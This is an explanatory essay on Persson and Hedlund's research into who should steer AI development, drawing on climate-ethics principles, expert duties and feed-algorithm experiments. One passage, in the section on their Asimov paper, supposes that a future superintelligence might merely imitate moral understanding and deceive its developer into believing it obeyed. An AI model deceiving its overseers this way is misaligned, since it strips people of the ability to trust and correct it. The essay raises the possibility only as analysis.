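# Erik Persson on the responsibility of AI developers and the role of experts in AI policy

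## Erik Persson's route to AI, and what he thinks ordinary people owe

Erik Persson is a reader in practical philosophy, the study of ethics and value, at Lund University in Sweden. He has written several papers with Maria Hedlund, a political scientist also at Lund, on who should make sure that artificial intelligence (AI) develops safely and democratically. They ask which of governments, companies, engineers and ordinary users have a duty to steer the technology, and how much power should come with that duty. They mostly leave the question of blame for past accidents to other writers.

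Persson came to AI from the ethics of species extinction. According to Lund University, his 2008 thesis, *What is Wrong with Extinction?*, dealt with theories for assigning value and moral status to species, and his research since then has covered the ethics of biodiversity, climate change, space exploration and AI. AI is a large but recent part of his work. Of the ten newest publications in Lund University's list of 80, four concern AI or robots (including two on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics), five concern space and one concerns climate adaptation.

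Persson's collaboration with Hedlund grew out of a project in which twelve senior researchers from twelve disciplines studied how the discovery or creation of new kinds of life would change our understanding of life (Persson, Abbott and colleagues, 2019, *How Will the Emerging Plurality of Lives Change How We Conceive of*). They also wrote a Swedish anthology for a wide audience. In his chapter, Persson disputed the claim that the ability to create life would lower its value. In another, Hedlund asked whose responsibility AI is, and raised the difficulty of making truly democratic decisions about a technology when everyone depends so heavily on experts. Hedlund had long been interested in this problem and had published a book in 2007 on expert influence over Swedish legislation on medical gene technology. Persson and colleagues list one funded grant application among the project's outcomes,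 and that grant paid for the work on AI.

The Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation funded the project from July 2019 to June 2023. According to Lund University's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development of Artificial Intelligence?*, the plan was to identify realistic ways of dividing responsibility today and compare their projected long-term effects on safety, democracy and the promotion of AI development. Hedlund and Persson put the question as "who should do what, and when" in the abstract of a talk published by Lund University (2020).

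Alongside their research, Persson and Hedlund taught an online course on AI, ethics and society with the psychologist Lena Lindström. *Some challenges in connection with the construction of a Massive Open Online Course* (Persson, Hedlund and colleagues, 2021) describes the course, which was part of a series on AI that the Swedish government had commissioned from Lund. It was meant especially for people who have to deal with AI at work without having studied it. The slides presenting the course, in *AI: Ethical and Societal Challenges* (Hedlund and Persson, 2022), summarize the problem of the whole project. To be responsible for the future of AI, one must be able to influence it, but a list of everyone with influence (developers, companies, users, governments) does not show how to divide the task among them. Dividing it requires some further value, such as fairness, and a decision about whom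 it should be fair to.

### Two senses of responsibility and two goals

Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and perhaps blameworthy, for something that has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to make sure that some future outcome comes about, whoever caused the present situation. Suppose a removal man cracks a step in a block of flats. He is answerable for the crack, while the landlord has to make sure that nobody falls because of it. The landlord need not repair the step personally, but must make sure that somebody does.

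The two senses of responsibility are connected. If the landlord does nothing and a tenant falls, the landlord is to blame for neglecting a duty. But the two have different conditions. Hedlund and Persson hold a person morally responsible in the backward-looking sense only if that person caused the harm, could have acted otherwise, and understood both the consequences and the relevant moral principles. Machine learning makes these conditions harder to meet because users and manufacturers have less control over what the system does. The basic condition for forward-looking responsibility is influence, which many people have to a small degree.

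Persson and Hedlund choose safety and democracy as the goals of this responsibility because values change. People a century from now may care about things that hardly anyone cares about today, so the best the living can do for them, on this view, is to make it probable that they exist and can choose their own values. Persson and Hedlund therefore define safety in absolute terms, as the survival of sentient biological life, including human beings. They define democracy as a system that gives citizens equal rights, and a real chance, to decide on their common affairs.

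With this argument, they don't have to list everything that is good, but it is not quite as neutral as it looks. Future people might prefer some other way of settling common matters, and handing them a democracy already imposes one generation's choice of value. The two goals also cover different groups, which one would expect a philosopher of species to notice. Safety includes animals, but only citizens get to vote on what happens after survival.

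### Five principles from climate ethics

By 2021 Persson had been working for some time on the related question of who should do what to prepare a town for floods and other effects of climate change. In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) try applying the principles from that debate to AI. Persson did most of the writing and supplied the ethical theory, Hedlund supplied the political and social theory, and they developed the ideas together.

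They discuss only moral, not legal, responsibility. They doubt that anything but an individual can bear it in a deeper sense, but for practical purposes they treat companies and states as agents too, as courts do. They also allow for a single scheme in which a state, a firm and a shopper may each get a share of the same task. That makes it awkward to weigh a state's needs against a consumer's, but they think it is closer to how resources move in the real world.

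One of their opening questions is whether consumers have a duty to avoid AI applications that collect user data and sell it to questionable businesses. They do not answer it, but it is a good test of their principles. For example, Karin might be choosing between a free AI photo editor that sells its users' data and a paid one that does not. The verdicts on her case are extrapolated from those principles.

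The principle of effectiveness gives responsibility to whoever can do the job best. It tends to assign it to big companies, influential international organisations and the governments of rich and powerful countries. Persson and Hedlund see no value in effectiveness for its own sake, but almost every other goal depends on it. Karin's choice affects one subscription, whereas a ban on selling such data would affect every photo editor in the country. That doesn't settle whether she owes anything, because environmental ethicists are still divided over whether individual action is effective, and Persson and Hedlund have no answer for AI either. The weakness they identify in the principle is that a division of labour that is efficient in theory will fail if the people who have to carry it out find it grossly unfair.

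There is some evidence on what people find fair, though it concerns floods. Persson, Knaggård and Eriksson (2021), in *Public Perceptions concerning Responsibility for Climate Change Adaptation*, surveyed residents of six Swedish municipalities on much the same five principles. Respondents supported desert, ability, efficiency and need, and gave less support to equal shares. When asked whether it does not matter who decides about adaptation as long as the measures are efficient, 31% agreed totally or nearly so and 24% disagreed totally or nearly so, which suggests that efficiency alone may not persuade people. Only 510 of the 6,000 people invited (8.5%) completed the questionnaire, and they were older and better educated than other residents, so the researchers draw conclusions only about the sample.

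Equality can mean that everyone has the same responsibility, or that responsibility is divided, equally or not, so that something else becomes more equal, such as the risks and benefits of AI. On the first reading, Karin would owe as much as the company that makes the app. Persson and Hedlund concede that differences in knowledge, power and money rule this out. *A Fair Distribution of Responsibility for Climate Adaptation* (Persson, Eriksson and Knaggård, 2021) had already met the same problem with towns. One can group individuals with individuals and companies with companies, but one still has to divide the task between the groups, and equality does not settle how.

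The second reading is stronger. Persson and Hedlund expect that including more groups in decisions about AI will bring in more perspectives, and that this will probably spread the benefits and risks more evenly. They also think it is urgent, because early advantages in wealth and technology tend to grow. But they offer no data for the empirical claim that wider participation probably leads to fairer results. Karin, for example, might well use her share of influence to get cheaper photo editing rather than to make the results fairer.

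The principle of desert needed the most change. In climate ethics it usually means that those who emitted more should do more. The future of AI has no comparable past damage to assign, so Persson and Hedlund base desert on risk instead: those who create risks of future harm, or potential for future benefit, carry more responsibility. Persson had already applied this idea to towns, where a property owner who replaces a lawn with asphalt raises the flood risk next door, regardless of how much that owner emits. The paper on towns appeared on 10 August 2021, two days before the journal received the AI article. Applied to AI, the principle gives companies and governments more responsibility than most individuals, and people who work with AI more than people who do not. The maker of the free photo editor has a lot of responsibility and Karin has very little, although her photographs may help to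 train the next version.

In the paper on towns, Persson and colleagues let merit reduce a person's remaining duty, so the owner who kept the lawn has already done a share. In the AI version, merit increases responsibility, because creating potential benefits adds to it just as creating risks does. This is coherent if responsibility is an honour for those who create benefits and a burden for those who create risks. But a careful developer and a reckless one then both end up with more responsibility, and since influence comes with it, the reckless one also gets more say. Persson and Hedlund see part of this problem when they note that relying on desert would strengthen those who are already influential.

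Persson and Hedlund depart furthest from the climate debate on need, which they define as vulnerability to the effects of AI. Most climate ethicists hold that the worst off should carry less of the burden, which makes sense when the task is to cut emissions or pay for sea walls. Persson and Hedlund think the same leniency is risky for AI, because people excused from guiding the technology also lose a say in it, and others might deliberately use the excuse to shut them out. Individuals are typically more vulnerable than organisations, so need is a reason to give individuals at least some responsibility, and to give more of it to the most vulnerable. For those who care about the outcome instead, Persson and Hedlund adapt Marx's slogan: AI should benefit the most vulnerable, and those most able should guide it towards that goal, with the vulnerable taking part in the decisions.

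Karin's case suggests that the argument from need works for citizens but hardly at all for customers. Suppose she is poor and belongs to a group that data brokers exploit. A duty to buy the paid editor would cost her money every month and give her no say in how anyone designs photo editors, since all she can do as a customer is leave. The link between duty and influence is much easier to believe in when she acts as a citizen, for example by joining a campaign or protesting against police use of biased systems.

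Ability, broadly defined to include knowledge, money, control and political influence, is another basis for assigning responsibility. Its appeal is partly effectiveness, as before, and partly the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If Karin cannot find out what either company does with her pictures, she has no duty to choose on that basis. Ability therefore limits every other principle. Assigning responsibility by ability also concentrates power, and Persson and Hedlund warn against giving one group too much responsibility, and with it too much influence. They add that the relevant knowledge may include ethics, political science and development studies as well as engineering.

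They also consider whether the principle works in reverse, so that "can" implies "ought". It clearly fails as a general rule, especially for technology, where being able to build something is no reason to build it. But if everyone already agrees that someone should guide AI in a desirable direction, and the only open question is who, it is fairly natural to think that anyone who can help should do so unless the burden is unreasonable. A few kronor a month may be a reasonable burden for Karin, though perhaps not if she is poor.

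### What the article concludes

The first of Persson and Hedlund's three findings is that the answers depend on how one reads each principle, but that different principles often lead to the same answer and even strengthen one another. Effectiveness, desert and ability all support giving more responsibility to companies, states and people who are already influential. Equality and need, read as rules about the distribution itself, support giving more to individuals and groups who now have little say. Read as rules about outcomes, they require putting able actors in charge but with broad participation, because those actors are unlikely to see every risk by themselves.

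The second finding is that anyone who assigns a responsibility must also accept that whoever bears it has corresponding influence. In their example, an annual meeting makes the board responsible for an organisation's finances but denies it the right to make financial decisions, which would be both immoral and irrational. They infer that giving underrepresented people more responsibility is a way of empowering them.

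This is the most original idea in the article and also the most open to objection. From the link between responsibility and influence, one can argue that Karin ought to share responsibility for AI, so others must give her influence, or equally that she has no responsibility because she has no influence. Persson and Hedlund need an independent reason to prefer the first argument, and it has to come from equality or need. In the case of the annual meeting, the body that assigns the duty also holds the power, but no one is in that position towards both Karin and a technology company. A government could come close by giving users legal rights over their data. Without something like that, Karin may end up with the duty but not the influence.

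In the third finding, they hold that ability always matters but is not fixed. If equality or need requires someone like Karin to take on more, she may have a duty to learn, and everyone else has a duty to help her become able. For governments and other institutions, this means making it possible for individuals to act responsibly. The flood survey lends this some support. When Persson and colleagues asked people what stopped them from adapting their homes to climate change, 52% of those who answered said they did not know what to do, and 5% said they lacked the stamina. People may give answers that flatter them, but public authorities can at least help those who don't know what to do.

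### How far the climate comparison goes

The two problems are most alike in structure. In both, many agents contribute, most of them by tiny amounts, and they range from households to ministries. Those with the most power to act are often not the ones most exposed to harm. So the old dispute about whether a single consumer's choice matters applies to Karin almost unchanged.

The comparison with climate change breaks down over measurement. Climate negotiators can count greenhouse gases in one unit, and a tonne does the same harm wherever someone emits it. Persson and colleagues found that the principle of equal shares was already hard to apply to local adaptation, which has no such unit. AI has none either, so nobody can calculate Karin's share of responsibility for a biased algorithm. The contrast between climate change as an existing problem and AI as a future one is weaker. Persson and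 Hedlund admitted in 2021 that AI had already done a fair amount of damage that needed repair, and as more accumulates, the ordinary, guilt-based version of desert becomes more applicable.

The paper on towns also covered a principle that was not carried over to AI, "beneficiary pays", which holds that those who profit from a harmful practice should bear its costs whether or not they took part in it. Persson and colleagues set it aside for towns because residents differ too little in how much they have gained from emissions, and because the gains are hard to trace. Both reasons are weaker for AI. A company's revenue from selling data is recorded in its accounts, and Karin also benefits from the free editor. The principle would have been worth including as a sixth.

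The last difference is how specific the goal is. A country can act on "cut emissions by half", but "guide AI in a desirable direction" is, as Persson and Hedlund acknowledge, very abstract, and responsibility may need more specific goals before it has any effect. Karin cannot work out from it which photo editor to choose, though the engineer who decides what data the editor collects has something definite to change.

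## The philosophical argument that AI experts have special duties

Engineers who decide what data an app collects, or what a feed shows first, can change things that customers cannot. Hedlund and Persson ask what follows from this in *Expert responsibility in AI development* (online 2022, print 2024). This time Hedlund did most of the writing, and Persson again supplied the ethical theory. They conclude that AI experts, as a profession, have some forward-looking responsibility for the foreseeable consequences of their technology, including harms that no employer asked them to think about. They also worry about the effect on democracy, because a duty to steer a technology brings power over it.

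They use "AI expert" to mean someone with first-hand technical knowledge, such as a researcher, developer, designer, programmer or engineer. A lawyer who studies AI doesn't count, however well informed. The restriction matters because the argument depends on what only technical people can do.

### From ability to duty

Hedlund and Persson want a safe and democratic future, so they assign responsibility on two grounds related to achieving it. One is capacity, the ability or competence to affect the future in a desirable way. The other is position, being well placed to bring something about. When somebody is injured in a fall in the street, a surgeon asleep at home has the capacity to treat the injury, and a passer-by is in a position to help. AI experts at work usually have both capacity and position. Influence is also required, as it was for ordinary individuals.

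On this view, experts have the same kind of duty as everyone else, but a greater one within their own field. Hedlund and Persson reject the objection that engineers only make neutral tools. A speed bump makes drivers slow down whatever they think of speed limits, and code that ranks posts also steers its users.

The next step comes from the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who argued in 2009 that scientists are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. Suppose a government asks whether face masks slow the spread of a virus, and the evidence is unclear. Scientists may make the spread worse by wrongly saying either yes or no. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the scientists are best able to do it. The worse the possible mistake, the more certainty they should demand before they speak. Many philosophers of science have disagreed and wanted to keep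 moral considerations out of scientific work.

Hedlund and Persson extend Douglas's argument twice. They first apply it to experts who are not scientists, because engineers also know things that outsiders cannot easily learn. This step is easy to accept, since an engineer who tells a manager that a system is ready for release is, like a scientist, making a factual claim that could be wrong.

The other, harder extension covers harm from technology that works exactly as intended, where there is no error to weigh. Here Hedlund and Persson rely on the ideas of recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows about an unjustified risk to others and goes ahead anyway, like a driver who speeds for fun. (Speeding to get an injured person to hospital may be justified.) A negligent person is unaware of the risk but should have known about it. Experts have a duty to avoid both, and because they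 know more than other people, they should be aware of more risks.

Douglas's argument only partly supports this extension. In her cases, scientists have to make the judgement because nobody else can assess the evidence. But once someone has described the side effects of a working product, a manager or a parliament can decide whether to accept them. So the experts' special duty is to notice and describe the side effects.

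### The programmer and the feed

Hedlund and Persson's main example is a programmer of recommender algorithms, the software that picks what each user sees on a social media site or in a search engine. Her company wants people to stay on its site so that it can sell more advertising, and her code learns what each user likes and shows more of it. The code works as intended, but users then see few opinions unlike their own and may come to think that everyone agrees with them. Hedlund and Persson argue that this makes people less tolerant and democratic debate harder. In a similar example from search, someone sceptical of vaccines who looks up "vaccination" may get results that discourage it, which suits that user but may be bad for everyone else.

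Amira has capacity, since the feature would not exist without people like her, and position, since she is writing it. She has some influence, though she shares it with managers, investors and users. If she knew that the feed would divide people and built it anyway without a good reason, she was reckless. If she never thought about it, but a reasonable person with her training would have, she was negligent. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, she is not responsible for it.

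So the verdict depends on whether the harm is real and whether she could have foreseen it. Hedlund and Persson based the claim that such algorithms polarise opinion on a 2019 mathematical model of how opinions spread, which is weak support for a claim about actual users.

### What experiments have found about feeds

Researchers have since tested the claim on people and found little support for the "filter bubble" part of it. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, manipulated video recommendations to create filter bubbles, and found limited effects on polarization. However, participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is weak evidence about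 the effects of years of use.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved political opinions to the right. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Switching did not significantly change affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

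Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. If they are right, the case for forward-looking responsibility is stronger, because a company cannot undo the effect just by turning the algorithm off.

Other experiments did change affective polarisation by changing which political posts people saw. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for a week. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about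 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the recent trend in American affective polarisation.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 users for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap in how warmly users felt toward the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if platforms made such changes themselves, partly because the experiment could not change the rankings on people's phones.

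Hedlund and Persson were therefore right that ranking code can affect politics, but the evidence is weakest for the isolation they described. The content the code promotes seems to matter more. The effects are mostly small and all of this evidence is about Americans, though a small effect on hundreds of millions of people could still matter to a democracy.

The findings make foresight look harder for Amira and testing more important. She could hardly have worked out by reasoning alone that a feed would change opinions about policy without changing hostility between the parties, but she could have asked for an experiment. Piccardi and colleagues had to intercept people's feeds with a browser extension, whereas her employer controls the feed and can run a similar test much more easily. Her position therefore gives her a stronger reason to investigate than Hedlund and Persson's discussion of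 foresight suggests.

### Can an expert plead ignorance?

If experts are responsible only for what they could foresee, Amira can avoid responsibility by saying that she foresaw nothing. Outsiders will have trouble contradicting her, because they would need her expertise to judge what she could have known. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem.

Hedlund and Persson reply that experts have a duty to make a reasonable effort to foresee effects on safety and democracy, beyond what the law and their managers require. They suspect that in some cases experts would foresee the side effects if they really looked for them. In those cases, Hedlund and Persson argue, companies treat the effects as somebody else's problem, so the people best placed to spot them aren't encouraged to look.

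This is a good reply, because outsiders can check effort more easily than foresight. A journalist or a judge may be unable to tell whether Amira should have predicted a change in political opinion, but can find out whether anyone at her company ran a test. The word "reasonable" is still vague. Hedlund and Persson deliberately leave aside how much an employee should sacrifice for the common good, which matters to Amira because she needs her salary.

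The size of the sacrifice depends partly on what a better feed would cost her employer. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit by less than half a minute a day and increased it on X. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes another experiment, by Jason Burton and colleagues, who suggest that regulation may be necessary because platforms may hesitate to adopt algorithms that threaten their business model.

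Hedlund and Persson illustrate a duty that goes beyond the job with the case of Frances Haugen, a computer scientist and former product manager at Facebook. In 2021 she told the US Senate and the European Parliament that Facebook's leaders knew its system amplified division and had misled the public about it. Hedlund and Persson do not treat her testimony as proven, but if it is true, the leaders cannot plead ignorance, and hiding what they knew makes their responsibility greater. Haugen took on forward-looking responsibility by speaking out after she found that attempts to fix the problem from inside were futile. On their account, her expertise and her new position outside the company together gave her the capacity to affect what happened next.

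In September and October 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and David Robinson left OpenAI. Coxon said that AI labs were gambling with people's lives (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, said that AI firms were not nearly careful enough (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio then called on safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies, though he granted that those who stay have far more information and resources with which to do good (Bengio, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*).

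### Do AI experts form a profession?

Amira can also say that she controls very little. She may be a freelancer who delivered one piece of code, while a manager decided what it was for and other people built the rest. This is the problem of many hands, in which a group seems responsible although no single member meets the conditions for responsibility. If no member is responsible, none of them has a reason to prevent the harm.

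One answer is to hold the group responsible, but a group has no mind and cannot intend or care about anything as a person can. Hedlund and Persson think this difficulty is smaller for organised groups, such as companies and universities, whose rules settle what counts as the group's aim or decision. They also think it is smaller for professions, because people accept a profession's values and duties when they choose to enter it, and the profession has exclusive rights in return for keeping up its standards.

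They therefore tentatively treat AI experts as a professional collective. This also helps with foresight, because they define what a collective knows as whatever would become known if all its members shared their knowledge effectively. One programmer may not see how a feed affects an election, but the whole field probably could if its members pooled their knowledge.

AI workers meet only part of this description. They choose their work, and many share habits and values, but they have no exclusive right to do it. A company can hire anyone it likes to write a recommender algorithm, whereas a hospital cannot hire an unlicensed surgeon. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics, but an engineer can spend a whole career in AI without joining the association, and expulsion would not stop anyone from working. Maastricht University's *AI's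 moral architects*, an account of doctoral research on AI developers, describes products with potentially hundreds of contributors and no real accountability for individual developers' choices.

The pooled knowledge is also doubtful, because what a profession would know if everyone shared their findings is of little use when employers stop them from sharing. Engineers at rival companies have good reasons not to tell one another what they have found, and their contracts often forbid it. If Haugen was right, Facebook's researchers knew about harms that the rest of the field could only guess at.

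Amira's company is a better candidate for collective responsibility than her profession, by Hedlund and Persson's tests. It has aims and a procedure for making decisions, and it can order a change to the feed. But a profession can give her a reason to disobey the company, which the company itself cannot do. A doctor who refuses an improper order, for example, can appeal to duties that all doctors share. So the argument works better as a reason to build a profession of AI experts than as a description of an existing one.

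### More responsibility, more power

The remaining objection is that society needs experts to deal with the risks of AI, but relying on them may compromise democratic values. Hedlund raised it in a seminar she gave without Persson in June 2024. In its title, given in Chalmers' *Forward-looking expert responsibility for AI development* (2024), she asked whether experts' forward-looking responsibility is "necessary but democratically undesirable". The same difficulty applies to the joint article, because experts who must prevent harm to democracy need some say over what counts as harm.

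The difficulty is clearest with "ethics by design", the proposal to build moral values into technology. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group also favoured it, but some critics say that it reduces human freedom. Hedlund and Persson answer that technology steers people anyway, so it may as well steer them towards good ends. They worry instead about who chooses the values, and don't want the choice left to Amira, the whole profession of AI experts or any other single group.

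Stray and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it is to avoid this. One of their rankings promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another chose political posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. The researchers picked two of the five rankings themselves and the other three through a peer-reviewed competition. All five are sensible, but each reflects somebody's idea of a good political conversation. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on average, and technical knowledge cannot settle whether a little less hostility is worth that.

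Hedlund and Persson (2024) gave developers much more discretion in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics?*, which turns the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws into duties for AI developers. In Asimov's stories, robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority, and a later law puts preventing harm to humanity above all three. Hedlund and Persson apply the duties to the recommender algorithm. Because they assume that damage to democracy harms humanity, they conclude that the developer has to protect a shared view of the world even if individual users would prefer personalised results. The developer must also ensure that the algorithm obeys only authorised users and stays as the developer intended.

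They think this works fairly well for present-day AI, but it lets the developer judge what is good for humanity, the power they wanted to keep from experts in 2022. They are less hopeful about a future superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. If it only imitated moral understanding, it could fool its developer into thinking it obeyed. If it became conscious, the developer might no longer be able to foresee what it would do, so they suggest adding a precautionary principle, under which society limits or bans some applications in advance.

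Their other paper on Asimov, *The Trolley Problem and Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, is about what robots themselves should do. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm. A robot can't obey both parts in the trolley problem, where it can save several people only by harming another. Hedlund and Persson (2024) discuss four solutions that Asimov used and conclude that all of them work, though with different implications for other dilemmas. They also recommend dropping the part of the law they call the active clause, to remove the conflict.

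In their article on experts, Hedlund and Persson try to limit experts' power by giving them a duty to inform. They say experts should explain how the technology works and warn politicians and the public about possible side effects, and public debate should then settle which values to promote. Their proposal is clearly better than asking people to trust the industry. In Ipsos' *Debating Responsible AI* (2023), a British expert complains that powerful people who talk about responsible AI usually mean "don't worry we'll take care of it", and calls this antidemocratic.

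But a duty to inform only partly limits expert power. Hedlund and Persson note that presenting facts requires choosing which ones to present, and because of the novice/expert problem, the public cannot easily tell what an expert has left out. Independent researchers who can check the experts' account would help more than the experts' good intentions. Much of the public debate also takes place on feeds that the experts built. Hedlund and Persson recognize this and say that experts must take responsibility for how their technology affects debate, but experts would then have to decide what a healthy debate looks like before the public can have one.

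Hedlund and Persson give Twitter as a hopeful example. The company commissioned a study of its own algorithm and in 2021 published the finding that the algorithm amplified the political right more than the left. Hedlund and Persson count the publication as an exercise of forward-looking responsibility. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm was still promoting conservative content in the summer of 2023, when Twitter had a new owner.

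## What people with influence over AI say about who is responsible

According to Hedlund and Persson's argument, AI experts have duties whether or not they accept them. But a duty that nobody recognises is unlikely to change much, so it matters how the people concerned would divide the responsibility. For *Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (2025), Hedlund and Persson interviewed people with influence over AI about who should ensure that it develops safely and democratically.

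The respondents worked at research institutions, private companies, think tanks, consultancies, parliaments and non-governmental organisations. Hedlund and Persson call them all experts, using the word more broadly than in their 2022 argument. A parliamentary adviser who has never written code could count as an expert in the interview study, but the 2022 case for special duties was based on technical knowledge, so it does not apply to such an adviser.

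In qualitative interviews, people answer in their own words and researchers look for patterns in their reasoning. The method is good for finding considerations that researchers would not have thought to include in a questionnaire. It is poor at showing how common a view is, because researchers usually choose respondents for what they know or do, not at random. Hedlund and Persson's abstract does not specify how many people they interviewed, how they recruited and questioned them, how they analysed the answers, or which actors the respondents named.

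### Influence and concrete measures

Hedlund and Persson report that the respondents disagreed about how to distribute responsibility but saw influence as an important basis for doing so. Several respondents thought of responsibility in terms of the concrete measures it would involve.

The view about influence is close to Hedlund and Persson's own, but it goes further. They treat influence as a condition of responsibility, which excludes some people but doesn't rank the rest. Karin, choosing her photo editor, and a minister drafting a law on data sales both have some influence, so both could be responsible. It follows that the minister should do more only if influence is also a basis for distributing responsibility. In 2021 Persson and Hedlund used a separate principle, ability, to reach that ranking.

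The respondents' own position affects how much weight their view deserves. Hedlund and Persson chose them because they had influence, so the principle that influential people should take responsibility applies to them, and people are more believable when they endorse a rule that burdens them. But on Hedlund and Persson's account responsibility also brings power, and influential people may like a rule that confirms their position. Much also depends on whom the respondents had in mind, since a researcher may be thinking of companies and someone at a company may be thinking of parliament.

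Concrete measures make up for the vagueness of a goal like "guide AI in a desirable direction", because an outsider can check whether a company tested a feed before releasing it. But forward-looking responsibility is for an outcome, and someone can complete every measure on a list without achieving it. If a landlord puts a warning sign beside a cracked step and the stairwell is too dark for anyone to read it, he still has to make the step safe.

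### People who think they have little influence

If responsibility depends on influence, people can decline responsibility by saying they have no influence. Many AI researchers did this in focus groups at a German research cluster that studies the basic principles of intelligence. Two sociologists and a philosopher from the cluster questioned 21 colleagues, from doctoral students to professors, and published the results in 2023. The participants came from eight of the cluster's roughly 40 projects and met in seven groups over Zoom during the Covid-19 pandemic.

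Most of the researchers found it hard to say how their work might affect society. Asked for the best possible outcome, they tended to describe a better model or a better experiment. At the start of a project, they thought it was too early to know what the research would lead to. They expected any harm to come later, when companies, governments or armies used the published results, and they did not think they could control that use. Taken together, these answers imply that researchers are never responsible for the consequences of their work.

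One professor thought misuse was unavoidable, because if 99 out of 100 scientists refuse to do something harmful, the last one can still do it. He added that this was no reason not to care. As an argument about influence, this assumes that refusing achieves nothing unless it prevents the harm altogether, but 99 refusals might delay the harm by years or leave the hundredth scientist without colleagues or money. The argument also doesn't excuse the hundredth scientist, who could prevent the harm by joining the others.

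Another professor, whose group worked on recognising faces and emotions, said small research results add up to systems governments can use for surveillance. He still thought individual conduct mattered, and compared it to giving up meat or driving. A postdoctoral researcher replied that it would be worse to leave the work to social media companies, and that researchers like her could warn legislators about what was possible. Her answer is close to the duty to inform that Hedlund and Persson propose for experts, but it is also convenient for her because it lets her carry on with the research.

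The participants were more willing to accept duties about their own conduct, such as working hard, running experiments properly and communicating openly. The three interviewers say this is because researchers control their own work but not what others do with it. These duties are forward-looking, but narrower than forward-looking responsibility in Hedlund and Persson's sense, because someone could fulfil all of them while helping to build the surveillance system. The interviewers suggest that researchers should also document their data and results systematically, so that those who later control the technology understand it.

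The setting may have shaped the answers, because doctoral students spoke in front of professors from their own projects and every interviewee was talking to a colleague. The interviewers do not generalise beyond their own institution, and they suspect that the answers partly reflect how far the interviewees were from a finished product.

Earlier interviews with people closer to products support that suspicion. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, who could easily see how AI might harm society but struggled to say who was responsible. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities. Engineers build AI systems from many ready-made modules that other people wrote, and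 the interviewees often did not think it was their job to answer the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. They face the problem of many hands, because each engineer can influence only their own module, while the harm may come from how the modules work together.

Influence is also divided over time. In 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, researchers interviewed AI practitioners and other staff at one multinational technology company. They found that products and business arrangements changed too often for responsibilities to stay fixed, and that engineers had little incentive to do the dull work of maintaining systems. Staff also faced personal and structural barriers to taking ownership of a product and its effects. *Tech workers' perspectives on ethical issues in AI development*, which reports data from the same years at a major AI company, adds that staff were particularly worried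 about unwieldy older systems that made it hard to create and release more ethical products.

The company interviews suggest that a developer's influence over a system can change over time, which the philosophical argument leaves out. Amira may have great influence over her recommender algorithm while she is writing it but none after she changes jobs, even though the algorithm keeps ranking posts. If responsibility follows influence, her employer has to pass her responsibility to someone with the time and knowledge to maintain her code. The researchers recommend that companies value maintenance more and treat responsibility as part of a shared culture rather than a property of individuals.

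More recent interviews show the same disagreement. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), some participants described responsibility for AI's effects on society as diffuse. Others assigned it to developers, arguing from knowledge rather than influence that only developers know how the systems work. One participant, who had sat on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation, described the refusal to say who was responsible as an obstacle to progress.

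### How specialists in AI risk divide the task

Interviews show how people reason, but a Delphi study comes closer to showing how strongly a larger group leans one way. Researchers question a panel several times and, between rounds, show its members one another's anonymous answers and reasons so that they can change their minds. The charts in MIT's *Responsibility* come from a Delphi study on who should address which risks from AI, and they show each actor's responsibility alongside its vulnerability.

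The study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. They considered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, and rated seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Specialists rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

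Developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored equally high on most of them. Members of the public affected by AI scored 2 or 3 on most risks, although the panel considered these people highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. The panel agreed most about who had primary responsibility and least about who had moderate responsibility.

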